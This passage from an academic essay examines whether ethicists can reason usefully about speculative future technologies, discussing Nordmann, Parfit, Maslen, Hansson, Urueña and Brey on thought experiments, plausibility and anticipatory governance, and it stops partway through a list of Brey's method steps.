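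On this account, whether the charge applies depends on how a writer uses a story. A philosopher might imagine a mind-reading machine to work out why people value private thoughts, and a lawyer might imagine the same machine to draft a privacy law. Nordmann exempts the philosopher, but other critics doubt that even the philosopher can learn much from imagining such a machine.

### Cases that stretch our concepts

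In 1978 Philip Abbott complained that philosophers who wrote about abortion discussed talking dogs and people who grow from spores, "everything in fact but fetuses growing in wombs". He doubted they could clarify morality by imagining circumstances in which its basis had disappeared. Hansson quotes him in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, along with two better-known warnings. Wittgenstein wrote that if we imagine certain facts differently, "you can no longer imagine the application of certain concepts". W. V. Quine objected to asking what logic requires for someone to remain the same person in unprecedented circumstances, because he thought this credited words with a "logical force" that people's past needs had never given them.

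The philosopher Derek Parfit's teletransportation example illustrates a worry about learning from imaginary technologies. A scanner destroys a traveller's brain and body while recording the state of every cell, then beams the information to a distant machine, which builds an exact copy. Has the traveller survived? In ordinary life a person's body and memories stay together, so nobody has needed a rule for cases where they separate. Mark Johnston, a philosopher at Princeton, made a similar point in an interview with the magazine The ORB. He said that our criteria for applying a concept are adequate for ordinary cases, which makes intuitions about teletransportation doubtful evidence.

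Parfit (1987) replied to a critic that he used such cases to throw light on our beliefs, not our concepts. Most people who imagine them have definite convictions about what would happen. Someone who is sure that the copy would be a different person has discovered that they believe survival takes more than memory and character. This is a good answer if the aim is to find out what people believe, but it does not show that the belief is true. Parfit also accepted that some cases are too strange to be much use, and said he had given little more than a glance to one in which two people fuse into one.

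The logician Alasdair Urquhart had a different complaint, which Nordmann quotes with approval. Urquhart thought that philosophers of mind relied on machines nobody could build, and that their arguments looked powerful only because they ignored how much time and memory computation needs. One of his targets was John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Suppose the book listed a reply to every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible sequences of 100 words. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, the book would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

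Searle meant his argument to cover every program, including the far more compact ones behind today's chatbots, so this calculation does not refute him. But it suggests why the example is so persuasive, since readers probably picture a clerk with a thick manual, and no such clerk could do the job.

Under Hansson's scope criterion, an example is relevant to a theory if and only if it falls within the range of cases the theory should cover. Nobody can refute a theory of how birds fly by watching butterflies. Similarly, an imaginary case about teletransported minds could count against a theory of personal identity meant to cover all conceivable conscious beings, but not against one meant to cover only the kinds of creature we know.

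Although the criterion sounds trivial, Hansson thinks that philosophers seldom say how far their theories reach. They usually assume that moral principles apply to every being we can imagine, and that our intuitions stay reliable in cases unlike any we have met. He proposes four tentative rules:

1. Philosophers may explore what follows if moral theories and intuitions do cover all imaginable circumstances.
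2. They may equally explore theories with a narrower scope, such as human beings in circumstances that we have no strong reason to think impossible.
3. They have to weigh the advantages of a broad scope against its costs. One cost is that a change which helps a theory with unrealistic examples may make it worse in real life.
4. They should state the scope of a principle, and preferably justify it.

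An example makes the third rule clearer. Suppose a philosopher worries that an imaginary creature would deserve all the food because it enjoys food a million times more than any human does. The philosopher might solve this by limiting how much any one individual's welfare can count, but the same limit could give the wrong answer about a real patient in extreme pain.

The criterion also permits very strange examples. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, cite the philosopher Adrian Walsh's argument that if somebody relies on a general moral principle, others may test it with cases that could never happen. This seems right, because a person who says "always" is making a much broader claim than someone who only wants to advise a hospital.

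### The surgeon and the perfect pill

Ethicists sometimes use imaginary drugs even when they want to advise hospitals. Hannah Maslen, then deputy director of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, proposed in *Speculating about technology in ethics* (2015) that the more an ethicist has to guess about a technology in such cases, the more the inquiry should stay theoretical. She wrote that examples of idealised technologies "can only generate theoretical knowledge, not practical recommendations".

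Some examples are plainly theoretical. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a God Machine, a computer that prevents very harmful acts by changing people's intentions. They used it to ask what freedom of action is and why it is valuable, and did not suggest building one.

Maslen's other example, which is easier to misuse, is Cognitive Enhancer X, an imaginary pill that is completely safe and removes fatigue. She thinks that asking whether a surgeon should have to take it can teach us about the scope of professional obligations and what we owe to people in our care, though she does not work through the case herself.

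Suppose a surgeon has been awake for twenty hours, and a patient will die without an operation that nobody else can perform. The surgeon already has a duty to operate as carefully as possible. Since the pill is safe, a surgeon who refuses it needs a reason other than side effects. One possible reason is that a hospital may tell its staff to wash their hands but not to alter their brains. Anyone who accepts this reason thinks professional duty has a limit that does not depend on risk. If someone still thinks the surgeon must take the pill, risk was probably their main objection to such requirements. We can then change one detail at a time. If the operation can wait until morning, the surgeon could sleep instead, so the duty seems to depend partly on what else would protect the patient.

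The pill has to be perfect because the thought experiment is meant to isolate one factor and vary it carefully. In the longer version of the post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Maslen says that guessing at the realistic features of a future drug might make a thought experiment less useful for this purpose.

The Royal College of Surgeons cannot use this thought experiment to decide what its guide, *Good Surgical Practice*, should require today. The closest real drug that Maslen discusses is modafinil, which keeps people awake. It has side effects and affects people differently. Even when it helps, it may not improve every mental capacity, and improving one may impair another. It also changes how much sleep people need afterwards, so a surgeon who stayed alert through one operation might be less fit for the next. At most, the thought experiment supports the conditional conclusion that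 if a drug removes fatigue without drawbacks, surgeons ought to take it. Modafinil does not meet that condition, so the conclusion does not establish whether surgeons ought to take it.

Maslen's rule is a little too strict. The perfect pill cannot justify a requirement, but it can help a college decide what to investigate, such as whether a drug that keeps surgeons awake also affects their judgement. The example can also expose a bad argument. If a committee member objected that taking a drug to stay alert is cheating, a colleague could ask whether the surgeon's patient in the example has any reason to mind. The committee could then drop that objection, but it would still need evidence about modafinil before recommending anything.

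She also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that, if surgeons should not have to take modafinil today, nobody will ever develop something more like Cognitive Enhancer X. A commenter on the post suggested drawing practical conclusions only once scientists understand how the imagined technology would work. People could discuss atom bombs productively in 1939, the commenter wrote, because physicists already knew about uranium fission and only the engineering remained. Understanding the science is a useful minimum requirement, but it does not show that a technology is close, since physicists understood nuclear fusion for decades without anyone managing to run a power station on it.

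### Looking at the present through an imaginary machine

Imaginary technologies can also help people notice things that already exist. Diane Michelfelder, a philosopher of technology, argued for this in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011), partly in response to Nordmann and Rip's complaint that nanoethics had become too futuristic. She drew on the history of environmental ethics, but mainly on examples from computing, to identify three uses for speculation. It can bring out important values that people would otherwise ignore, help them see an issue differently, and let them ask questions that nobody would otherwise ask. She thought the third was perhaps the most important. Speculation of this kind could have helped the genome project's ethicists, who did not examine whether the project was a good idea.

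Tess Johnson and Elizabeth Chloe Romanis ask how speculation relates to "translational" bioethics, which aims to change policy, research or clinical practice. They argue that speculation can be a way to examine present problems, preparation for later practical work, or a subject in its own right.

Their best examples of a lens involve the artificial placenta, a device for gestation outside the body. The current technology cannot replace pregnancy. Romanis and colleagues imagined people using a more advanced version to coerce pregnant patients, and concluded that medicine should stop treating pregnancy as a conflict between patient and fetus. Claire Horn imagined a world in which white women could choose whether to use the device but black women were forced to. These stories reframe an existing problem, as Michelfelder recommends, and make it harder to ignore. Evidence that the problem exists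 has to come from research on how doctors treat pregnant patients now, not from the stories.

Speculation has a more mixed record as preparation. Johnson and Romanis cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. They think it prepared the way for questions about whether spending hours online makes a life go better. This gives Nozick rather too much credit, since parents could worry about video games without reading him, and most players, unlike people in the machine, know they are playing a game. They also cite the Moral Machine, a website where the public chooses whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash. The answers show what people say they would prefer, but car makers still have to decide whether to follow those preferences and work out how often such choices would arise.

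Johnson and Romanis also defend speculation about what people ought to do with technologies that may never exist, whether or not it leads to practical work. They compare this to advising doctors, before an election that might change the abortion law, on what they should do under either government. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the election will take place and has only a few likely results, while an ethicist who asks how to regulate a "posthuman" future has no short list of likely outcomes to consider.

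They accept that this kind of work needs safeguards. Researchers should say that they are speculating, explain what is currently possible, avoid treating a technology's arrival as inevitable, and state the values they take for granted. For example, some philosophers have proposed artificial placentas as a compromise over abortion, because a woman could end a pregnancy without the fetus dying. Romanis and a colleague objected that this assumes abortion is a problem to solve, when someone else might start from the view that it is healthcare.

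Nordmann could agree to most of these safeguards, but academics have reasons to neglect them. Johnson and Romanis say that bioethicists under pressure to publish tend to present their subject as urgent. They also cite a finding that, in some cases, universities earn six or seven times as much from work that affects the economy, society or policy as from research publications. A philosopher with a good thought experiment therefore has an incentive to present it as policy advice.

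More recently, De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, proposes that the method depend on how far a technology has developed, as measured by a scale of "ethics readiness" modelled on the levels engineers use to describe a technology's maturity. At the lowest levels, ethicists should examine the hopes, assumptions and concepts that people bring to a technology. They should pay more attention to its consequences as these become clearer. This resembles Maslen's rule, but it gives ethicists more to do at the early stages.

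Other researchers use speculation to find out what the public thinks. Li, Raz and Minari (2026), in *Reimagining reproductive futures*, discuss speculative design, which uses imagined scenarios to provoke debate about reproductive technology. *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (2026) asked participants to imagine voice assistants that would support older people and the relatives who care for them. The researchers chose this method partly because they could analyse what participants imagined to uncover the participants' values, which is the first of Michelfelder's uses.

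*The Use of Speculative Fiction in Future-Focused Health Care Research* (2026) includes a short story set in 2055, when AI monitors patients at home and hospitals treat only emergencies. The paper clearly states that the story is meant to explore possible futures, not forecast probable ones. But the story gives a specific year and is written in the present tense, so it could easily sound like a forecast if quoted without that explanation.

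### If the technology never arrives

A reader can test any of these arguments by asking whether its conclusion would still hold if the technology never arrived. If surgeons have a right to refuse changes to their own brains, they have it whether or not anyone invents the perfect pill, but a rule requiring them to take the pill would be pointless if the pill didn't exist. Similarly, doctors can stop treating pregnancy as a conflict even if nobody ever builds a full artificial womb, but a law on artificial wombs would then have no use.

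Sometimes only part of an argument about an imaginary technology would be useful if the technology never arrived. Ian Stoner discusses a short story by Eileen Gunn in which Margaret, an office worker, seeks radical genetic enhancements to win a job in middle management. Readers can see that the enhancements are unlikely to make her life better. Stoner argues that we are enough like Margaret for the story to support the conclusion that such enhancements would probably be a mistake for us too. If nobody ever sells them, this advice will never help anyone make a choice. But the story may still teach readers something about changing themselves to please an employer, which people can do without genetic engineering. Readers have reason to be cautious about both lessons, because Gunn decided how things would turn out for Margaret.

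Passing the test doesn't prove a conclusion true, because intuitions about strange cases can mislead us. A conclusion that fails needs a different kind of support, though it may still be right. De Jong points out that large quantum computers could undermine today's security protocols. If nobody ever builds such a computer, replacing those protocols because of it will have been unnecessary. Anyone who recommends replacing them now therefore needs evidence from physicists and engineers about how likely the computer is and how soon it might arrive.

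## Can people today judge a future whose inhabitants will hold other values?

Nordmann thinks that some questions about future technology would remain unanswerable even with a perfect forecast. Suppose everybody knew that people in 2150 will share their thoughts directly with one another. Someone alive today might be horrified by the loss of mental privacy, while the people of 2150 might think that keeping thoughts private is lonely or slightly rude. It is unclear whose values an ethicist should use to judge whether that world is good.

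Rebecca Roache set this complaint aside in a footnote, but it is Nordmann's deepest argument because it does not depend on how likely the technology is.

### Four places to stand

In *If and Then*, Nordmann contrasts two ways of asking about technology. People can ask what the future will bring and how to prepare for it, or they can ask what a technology could do about present problems and why anyone should change the present in the way its promoters want. He thinks that only the second approach gives an ethicist somewhere to stand. An ethicist who takes the first has four options, and he rejects them all:

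- **Fixed human nature.** The ethicist could measure the future against an unchanging human nature, but this is historically implausible and relies on an unwarranted metaphysical assumption.
- **The status quo.** The ethicist could use present conditions as the measure, but the choice is arbitrary, and the question already assumes that those conditions will have gone.
- **Paternalism.** The ethicist could tell future people what is good for them.
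- **Laissez-faire.** The ethicist could decline to judge, because whatever happens will result from choices that people made more or less carefully.

The list is incomplete, as Nordmann admits it may be. An ethicist could also ask whether the people of 2150 would be able to stop sharing their thoughts if they came to dislike it. This test assumes that people will still care about being able to change their minds, which is safer than assuming they will care about privacy as much as we do. It does not assume a fixed human nature or require prescribing what anyone should prefer.

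Present values are also a better guide than he suggests. Someone in 1960 might have objected to nearly everybody carrying a device that can record where they go. Many people now accept this, perhaps partly because they have grown used to it, but stalkers and secret police can still exploit the records. Later approval does not show that the earlier objection was mistaken. If it did, anyone could justify a technology by waiting until its users liked it.

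Paternalism normally means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Judging that a future society would be worse than ours doesn't interfere with anyone, though acting on that judgment might, especially if later generations could not undo the effects. But people today cannot avoid shaping later generations' choices, since funding a technology shapes them as surely as banning it does. The worry about paternalism is therefore a good reason to prefer reversible decisions, but it does little to justify avoiding judgment altogether.

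Later in the same discussion, Nordmann allows people to evaluate other cultures, the past and envisioned futures, as long as they know that their values "are not shared" there. In his account, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas recognises as a social scientist that modern values are contingent, but as a moral agent has to judge by the principles available to him. This is sensible, but it means that an ethicist who openly judges the world of 2150 by today's values has done nothing wrong. Nordmann can still object if the ethicist also takes the arrival of that world for granted, but that is his earlier complaint about dropping the "if".

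### A crowd of Gandhis

Nordmann also makes a stronger claim, that it is "strictly speaking impossible to imagine ourselves as something other than we are". He only sketches the argument, and refers readers to the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy for a fuller one. He argues first that we remain ourselves whenever we imagine being different. Even people who wish they had another body or another life want something better for themselves. He also argues that nobody is in a position to say what would improve humanity as a whole. More people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King might seem an improvement, but Nordmann wonders whether they would start fighting one another.

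Nordmann thinks debates about enhancement hide this difficulty by treating a person as a set of separate traits, which was also his objection to Bostrom and Ord. People turn "smart" into "smarter" and "strong" into "stronger", and he observes that the resulting wishes, such as to live longer, jump further and sleep less, resemble upgrades to consumer products. This is a good criticism of anyone who assumes that more of a trait is always better, because whether a stronger memory would improve someone's life depends on what they would remember. But many decisions do not require a picture of an improved humanity; someone with migraines, for example, can see that having fewer would be better.

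"Strictly speaking impossible" is also too strong. Nordmann finds it easy to imagine composing like Beethoven or playing the piano like Glenn Gould, because education and practice are familiar ways to improve. So people can imagine being different when they know something about how the change happens. A couple deciding whether to have a child cannot know exactly how parenthood will change what they care about, but they can ask parents. Life in 2150 is very hard to imagine because there is nobody from that time to ask, but imagining it would become easier as people gained experience of the technology, since the first users could describe it to the next.

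In a footnote, Nordmann considers people who welcome a transformation because they cannot imagine it, as someone might welcome falling in love. He grants that they do not need to picture their future selves. But anyone who expects technology to produce a less limited human being does need some idea of what that being would be like. It is fair to demand this of promoters, and equally of critics who are sure that the new human would be worse.

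### Poisoning people in 500 years

People today can object to harming a distant generation even if its values will differ from theirs. Suppose a government buries radioactive waste in containers that will leak after 500 years. Nobody knows what the people living nearby will believe or how they will govern themselves, but the waste could give them cancer, and they will almost certainly not want that. The government can conclude that it should use better containers without imagining what it would be like to be one of those people.

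In his 2014 paper on anticipation, Nordmann accepts that people have obligations towards the future. He also discusses a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the atmosphere. He thinks it appropriate to consider whether people could sustain this, since anyone who came to rely on it would have to continue it forever. This involves judging a technology nobody was using and a burden on people who might live centuries later. He finds such a judgement acceptable partly because volcanic eruptions provide a precedent.

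The argument therefore allows moral concern for later generations, provided that it covers only judgements that depend on values likely to change. But this restriction also limits Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics. A brain implant that caused bleeding would be bad for almost anybody, so an ethicist could discuss that harm without knowing what people will value in 2150. Whether sharing thoughts would feel intimate or intrusive depends much more on who is sharing them.

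People today may be able to learn something about future values. Hopster, writing in the journal Prometheus, describes research on how values change, including historical studies of moral revolutions and attempts to anticipate how technology and morality will develop together. Nobody has shown that such research can forecast the values of 2150. But most of the people who will be living ten or twenty years from now are already alive. Many of the ethicists who discussed genetic testing in 1995 were still around when companies began selling home tests in 2007, and their values had probably not changed much. Nordmann's argument is much stronger against visions of a distant transformation than against early work on a technology that will arrive within a decade or two.

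### The next moment and the new era

In his 2014 paper, Nordmann extends his argument beyond enhancement to anticipatory governance, the attempt to build institutions' capacity to steer new technology early. He asks whether such governance needs any knowledge of the future, and distinguishes two meanings of "anticipation".

For Nordmann, the trivial future is the next moment in the world as we know it. If someone asks whether you will go to work tomorrow, your answer is about "the daily grind". A non-trivial future is a different world, which begins when new technology separates one era from the next. People in it will have fitted the technology into their lives and values, so they will be different too.

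People can prepare for surprises in the trivial future. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, pilots practise engine failure in a thunderstorm, and learner drivers are taught that a child may run after a ball. They know such things can happen because similar things have happened before. Nordmann wants institutions to prepare for technological surprises in the same way, by learning quickly and taking little for granted. He thinks historians can help. For example, someone assessing a promise to deliver drugs precisely to diseased tissue could look at what became of earlier promises about "rational drug design".

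James Wilsdon (2014), whose half-sentence about enhancement moving from science fiction to the market had annoyed Nordmann in 2007, supported this emphasis on history. He also asked what skills people would need to practise anticipation and how policy-making organisations would have to adapt.

Nordmann uses an experiment with physics students to argue that knowing the future and anticipating it are different abilities. The students had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it would bounce on a marked spot. A ball dropped from one metre takes about 0.45 seconds to land and keeps moving forward at the runner's speed, so someone running at four metres per second has to release it about 1.8 metres before the spot. The students knew the law of inertia, but many let go directly above the spot, which was too late. Nordmann suggests that basketball players can do the task well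 without knowing the law.

This shows that knowledge is not enough, but it is weak evidence that people can do without it. Basketball players have practised thousands of times, but no society can practise introducing memory implants that often. When people have only one attempt, as with the first crewed landing on the Moon, they have to rely much more on calculation and simulation.

Nordmann also thinks that trying too hard to imagine the future can make people miss what is happening around them. His example is fracking, which releases oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock. The idea was not new, but he says it surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence about what the assessors were studying. Even if he is right, their mistake was to consider only new technologies.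 An assessor who had asked what would happen if an old drilling method became cheap would also have been anticipating the future.

Nordmann's boundary between the trivial future and a new era is less sharp than his argument needs. An aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station combines two kinds of accident, and he treats it as a version of something familiar, but it is hard to say how new a combination must be before it belongs to another era. Climate change raises the same problem. He says that a statement that the oceans will have risen by a given number of metres by 2025 is about the trivial future, while a statement that climate change will have become catastrophic by then is about a new era that nobody can know. Yet a large enough rise would itself be a catastrophe, so the same measurement could confirm both statements. The past gradually becomes a less reliable guide as the world becomes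 less familiar.

### Plausibility squared

Many people who write scenarios reply that they are only describing what is plausible. In *(Im)Plausibility²*, Nordmann tries to show that even this is harder than it sounds. He defines the plausible as a serious possibility, something that would not greatly surprise us if it happened in a given world. To count as plausible, a technology first has to pass several less demanding tests:

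| Test | What it requires | Something that passes but fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | It involves no contradiction | A perpetual-motion machine |
| Physically possible | It breaks no law of nature | A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan |
| Technically possible | Human beings could do it on this planet | The hydrogen economy, while making hydrogen takes more energy than it yields |
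| Feasible | It also fits existing money, laws and infrastructure | Horse-drawn buses as public transport today |

The hydrogen example is a poor one. Splitting water always takes more energy than burning the hydrogen returns, just as charging a battery takes more energy than the battery returns. People use both to store energy, so the loss does not make either one infeasible. But the horse-drawn buses are a good example of something entirely feasible that is still hard to take seriously.

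The tests also work for imaginary worlds, and readers apply something like them when they complain that a character in a science fiction novel has behaved oddly. Judgment becomes harder when a writer presents the imaginary world as the future, because readers then have to judge how plausible it is that our world will become this one, as well as how plausible an event would be within it. Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared". In a world where machines can read minds, police might plausibly arrest people before they commit crimes, but that world is itself implausible. He considers a climate catastrophe quite plausible, but thinks it extremely implausible that people would respond by hanging huge mirrors between the Earth and the sun.

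The probability that an imagined world will arrive can be multiplied by the probability that something would happen in it, as in any story with several steps. Estimating these probabilities is harder. Nordmann accepts that people can judge what is plausible within an imagined world about as well as in the actual one, so most of the difficulty must lie in judging whether that world will arrive.

He adds that the people making the judgement will have changed by then, and cannot now adopt their later point of view. This is a more serious problem for evaluating the future than for forecasting it. A historian can explain why two men fought a duel without sharing their idea of honour. Similarly, someone who knew enough about a future society could work out what its people were likely to do without knowing whether to approve.

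Nordmann argues that high stakes do not make an idea plausible. He uses the same example as Roache, a particle collider, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He says the possibility that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth remains "simply implausible", however terrible that would be, and did not deserve sustained discussion. He therefore treats plausibility as a threshold, whereas Roache would weigh a small probability against a large loss. A threshold saves people from investigating every frightening story. But Nordmann concedes, in his own account of these terms, that reality includes much that once seemed implausible, so the threshold will sometimes exclude things that later happen.

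Other researchers have tried to make plausibility easier to assess. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) counts a scenario as sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence that it could occur. It proposes indications to look for and illustrates them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. This approach seems useful for a city that researchers can already study, but it would help much less with a society of mind readers, because there would be little evidence to collect.

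Nordmann proposes removing the word "future" from these claims. One way is to treat the world of mind readers as merely imaginary and ask whether it is attractive enough to justify paying for research. The other is to treat mind reading as an immediate extension of current research and ask whether police might arrest people on that basis in today's world. He thinks many claims would fail the second test. He also complains that people who commission technology assessments often want to know what disruptive technologies will do, which is "the impossible demand" to judge plausibility squared.

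### Worlds to visit and worlds to aim for

As an alternative to anticipation, Nordmann recommends writing "a different world is imagined here" rather than "this imagined future is a different world". Readers can then judge that world as tourists would, looking at how other people live and perhaps trying to adopt some of their customs at home, knowing that the customs will change in the process. Nordmann thinks we can judge the imagined people's lives without paternalism because nobody claims they are our descendants.

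This is a good way to find out what people want, but it does not remove the problem of paternalism. Suppose a town compares two imagined versions of itself, one without cars and one full of self-driving taxis. The residents prefer the first and build it. Their grandchildren will grow up in that town and may wish it had taxis. If it was paternalistic for the residents to judge the town as a possible future, it can hardly stop being paternalistic because they called it a proposal and then built it.

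The future can also serve as a standard. People can act for the sake of a world with more welfare and justice without believing that current research will lead there. Nordmann compares this to a distinction that Dupuy and the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum draw between occurring time and projected time. In occurring time, events form a continuous series, so people are tempted to extrapolate from the present. In projected time, people imagine a future that they absolutely desire or detest, and use that image to decide what to bring about or avoid.

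Nordmann says that such a standard need not come with a causal path from the present to the future it describes. But people who want to act on it need some idea of what would bring them closer to that future. A government that wants to end hunger may have to choose between irrigation and new crops, and it can't work out which will succeed from its idea of a just world. Nordmann would presumably look to history and existing trends, which will often be enough, though they help least with a technology that has no close precedent.

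He prefers standards to forecasts partly for political reasons. He thinks that people who compare emerging technology to a rising tide have already accepted that they can only brace for it, or at best modify its course. He also thinks that trying to design the future encourages an illusion of control over history, and he finds this illusion even in attempts to solve the Collingridge dilemma. He would rather examine technological futures as people's present hopes, fears and promises. In *On "not having a future"*, Martin Sand (2019) likewise argues that visions already affect the present and that people can study them there.

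### Replies from the people who look ahead

Urueña argues that Nordmann defines anticipation too narrowly, as preparation based on knowledge of what may come. Other writers also use the word for thought experiments and for examining present visions, both of which Nordmann recommends. The dispute is therefore partly about the word's meaning, but not entirely, because people who commission scenarios may treat them as forecasts whatever their authors intended.

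Cynthia Selin, who studies uses of the future at Arizona State University, regretted that Nordmann had little background in futures studies. According to Urueña, she pointed out that researchers in that field systematically study different uses of the future and use methods with different aims. Selin had described one example, the NanoFutures project, in *Negotiating Plausibility* (2011). Its team developed plausible visions of a world with nanotechnology, asked members of the public which they preferred, and used the answers to refine the visions.

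Nordmann questions the need for knowledge of the future "no matter how tentative or qualified", so his objection already covers scenarios that are not meant as predictions. Calling a vision plausible is still a claim about what might happen. But Selin and her colleagues came close to what Nordmann recommends when they asked people which vision they preferred, since a person can prefer one vision to another without believing in either.

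The philosopher Marianne Boenink made a better reply. As Urueña summarises it, she argued that scenarios do not aim to predict, and that careful writers emphasise that events could go differently. This applies to techno-moral scenarios, stories of how a technology and moral views about it might change each other. These stories include the changed values that Nordmann says are missing when people judge a future from their own point of view. He cites Boenink's work with Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding when he raises this problem.

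A reader who sees moral views develop in two different directions gets some practice in questioning their own reactions. Flight simulators give pilots similar practice, but engineers base them on real aircraft, while scenario writers have to invent much of how values change. Boenink's reply still meets the charge that people who look ahead ignore changes in values, but it leaves open which values should count when present and future people disagree.

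Simone van der Burg (2014), in *On the Hermeneutic Need for Future Anticipation*, defended a different purpose for anticipation. In Urueña's summary, she thinks that anticipation helps people reflect on what their decisions mean, so that they do not make them blindly. It does not have to give them knowledge of the future. Nordmann could accept much of this, since he says in a footnote that even someone who throws a switch has an image of the future in mind. But he denies that people need to treat the imagined world as one that may come about.

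Van der Burg seems to have the better case here. Saving for a child's education matters to parents because the child may really go to university. They are not contemplating an alternative world to see whether they like it. But they can find saving meaningful and still be wrong about what the child will want. Van der Burg's reply therefore weakens Nordmann's conclusion that anticipation is unnecessary, but it does not answer his argument that we cannot judge from the point of view of people who have changed.

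David Guston, a founder of anticipatory governance, criticised the refusal to look ahead in a 2013 chapter that Nordmann quotes. Guston feared that an "ethical ostrich that hides from the future to focus on the present" might help perpetuate present injustices. This concern does not answer the argument about intelligibility, because if people cannot judge a transformed world, they cannot do so even when failing to judge it causes harm.

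Guston's point is stronger as an objection to Nordmann's practical advice. If critics stop discussing what a technology might do, its promoters may be the only people left describing the future. Nordmann answers that critics can still imagine better worlds and judge the promoters' visions by them. He thinks he and Guston share the same political values but disagree about whether people who anticipate the future are exercising their freedom or accepting that technology will decide the future for them.

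Whether people today can judge a future whose inhabitants hold other values probably depends on how they use the forecast. Villagers who foresee a flood have time to build a dam. The genome project's ethicists assumed a technology was coming and prepared rules for it, so Nordmann's charge fits them better.

Nelson, Selin, Guston and colleagues later wrote a commentary on iBlastoids, laboratory-grown structures that resemble early embryos. They describe the aim of anticipatory governance as "the democratic alignment of innovation with societal needs and values", and admit that it is hard to identify what foresight and public engagement should focus on. But scientists can already make iBlastoids, so the public can start with an actual object and the values people hold now. Later generations may think quite differently about embryos, and they can write their own rules as long as the first ones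 are easy to change.

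## How can ethicists look ahead without treating guesses as facts?

Ethicists who look ahead usually start from a picture of the future, such as a forecast, a story or a company's promise. Urueña separates four modes of anticipation by what people do with that picture:

| Mode | What people do with a picture of the future | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivist | Treat it as what will probably happen | A forecast of a technology's effects |
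| Strategic | Treat it as a target to reach or avoid | A plan or roadmap |
| Exploratory | Compare it with other futures that seem plausible or desirable | A set of different scenarios |
| Critical-hermeneutic | Ask who made it, what they assumed and what they wanted | An interpretation of present hopes and fears |

The modes often occur together. Someone who takes an umbrella after reading a forecast of rain relies on a prediction and has a plan to stay dry. People can drop the "if" in any of them. A planner may forget that the target was only a choice, and a reader of four scenarios may remember the most exciting one as what will happen.

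### Studying the vision instead of the future

Vision assessment belongs to the critical-hermeneutic mode ("hermeneutic" means interpretive). An assessor examines a vision that is already in circulation and does not have to decide whether it will come true. Urueña's example is transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body with technology. The assessor first separates its factual assumptions, such as what nanotechnology will be able to do, from its values, such as its attitude to the body. The assessor then compares the factual assumptions with current scientific knowledge and asks who promotes the vision, why it is popular, and who would win or lose. These findings are about people and knowledge in the present, so they can inform a funding decision even if the imagined technology never arrives.

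In 2010, Armin Grunwald examined the case against speculative nanoethics. He reasoned that if the critics were right, large parts of the field were misguided and it needed a radical change of direction, and that if they were wrong, somebody had to show why. He partly agreed with them, writing that much of the debate about enhancement "can truly be called pure speculation" (quoted in Rueda, 2023, *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*). But *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) explains that he thought Nordmann and Rip had confused applied ethics with what he called explorative philosophy.

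An applied ethicist advises people who have a decision to make, such as whether to approve a sunscreen, and needs evidence about the product. An explorative philosopher asks what a vision of the future means, what idea of a human being it contains, and how much anybody knows about that future. Grunwald accepted speculation as long as ethicists make clear what kind of knowledge supports it and never classify their reflections on it as applied ethics. Under these rules, a philosopher could discuss why some people regard death from old age as a technical failure, but could not use the prospect of immortality to tell a government what to fund.

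Grunwald also thought that far-off visions deserve study because they affect what people do now. Sand quotes his later remark that assigning meaning to a new technology is "the most upstream point reachable" in debates about it. For example, people were arguing about whether nanotechnology was a new industrial revolution or a new kind of coating long before anyone had built a nanomachine, and their answer could affect the field's budget.

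Grunwald's second condition is a little too strict, as one of Rueda's own thought experiments shows. Some philosophers had proposed moral enhancement to deal with climate change. Rueda imagined an extremely cheap, completely safe pill that would raise people's moral abilities far above the normal human range. He argued that even with this perfect pill, such a programme would be very hard to carry out and would face huge problems of collective action. If this is right, governments should not rely on a worse pill either. This is practical advice that still treats the pill as hypothetical, because it does not depend on anyone inventing it. But if Rueda had found that the perfect pill would solve the problem, we could not infer whether a real one would.

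Assessors also have to choose which visions to study, and their choice can make some futures seem more important than others. Sand complains that assessors have paid most attention to the visions of a small group of highly educated, well-off men from the northern hemisphere. He retells the historian Patrick McCray's account of a meeting in Los Angeles in August 1977, where the physicist Gerard O'Neill presented his plans for space colonies to about a thousand enthusiasts. Laid-off workers stood outside with signs that read "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". An assessor who analysed only O'Neill's plans might expose his assumptions very well, but would still have treated his future as the one worth discussing. Assessors could ask the workers too, though Sand points out that many people have no technological vision of their own, or no means of promoting one.

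### Levels, forecasts and a checklist

Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, wanted ethicists to give more specific advice about devices that did not yet exist. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) describes two ways to deal with uncertainty about what those devices will be. Ethicists can consider only the features that nearly every version of a technology will have. For example, people knew early on that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it. Alternatively, ethicists can forecast particular devices and uses, which reveals many more issues but makes mistakes more likely. Brey prefers forecasting, to the extent that forecasts can be reliable.

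His method, anticipatory technology ethics, has three levels. At the technology level, ethicists examine a collection of techniques, such as genetic engineering. At the artefact level, they examine things people make with such techniques, such as a smartphone that records its owner's location. At the application level, they examine particular uses, because the same artefact can be used for different purposes. Doctors, for example, can give morphine to relieve pain or to end a patient's life.

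Ethicists who use the method work through the following steps:

1. They ask engineers how the technology works and where it is going.
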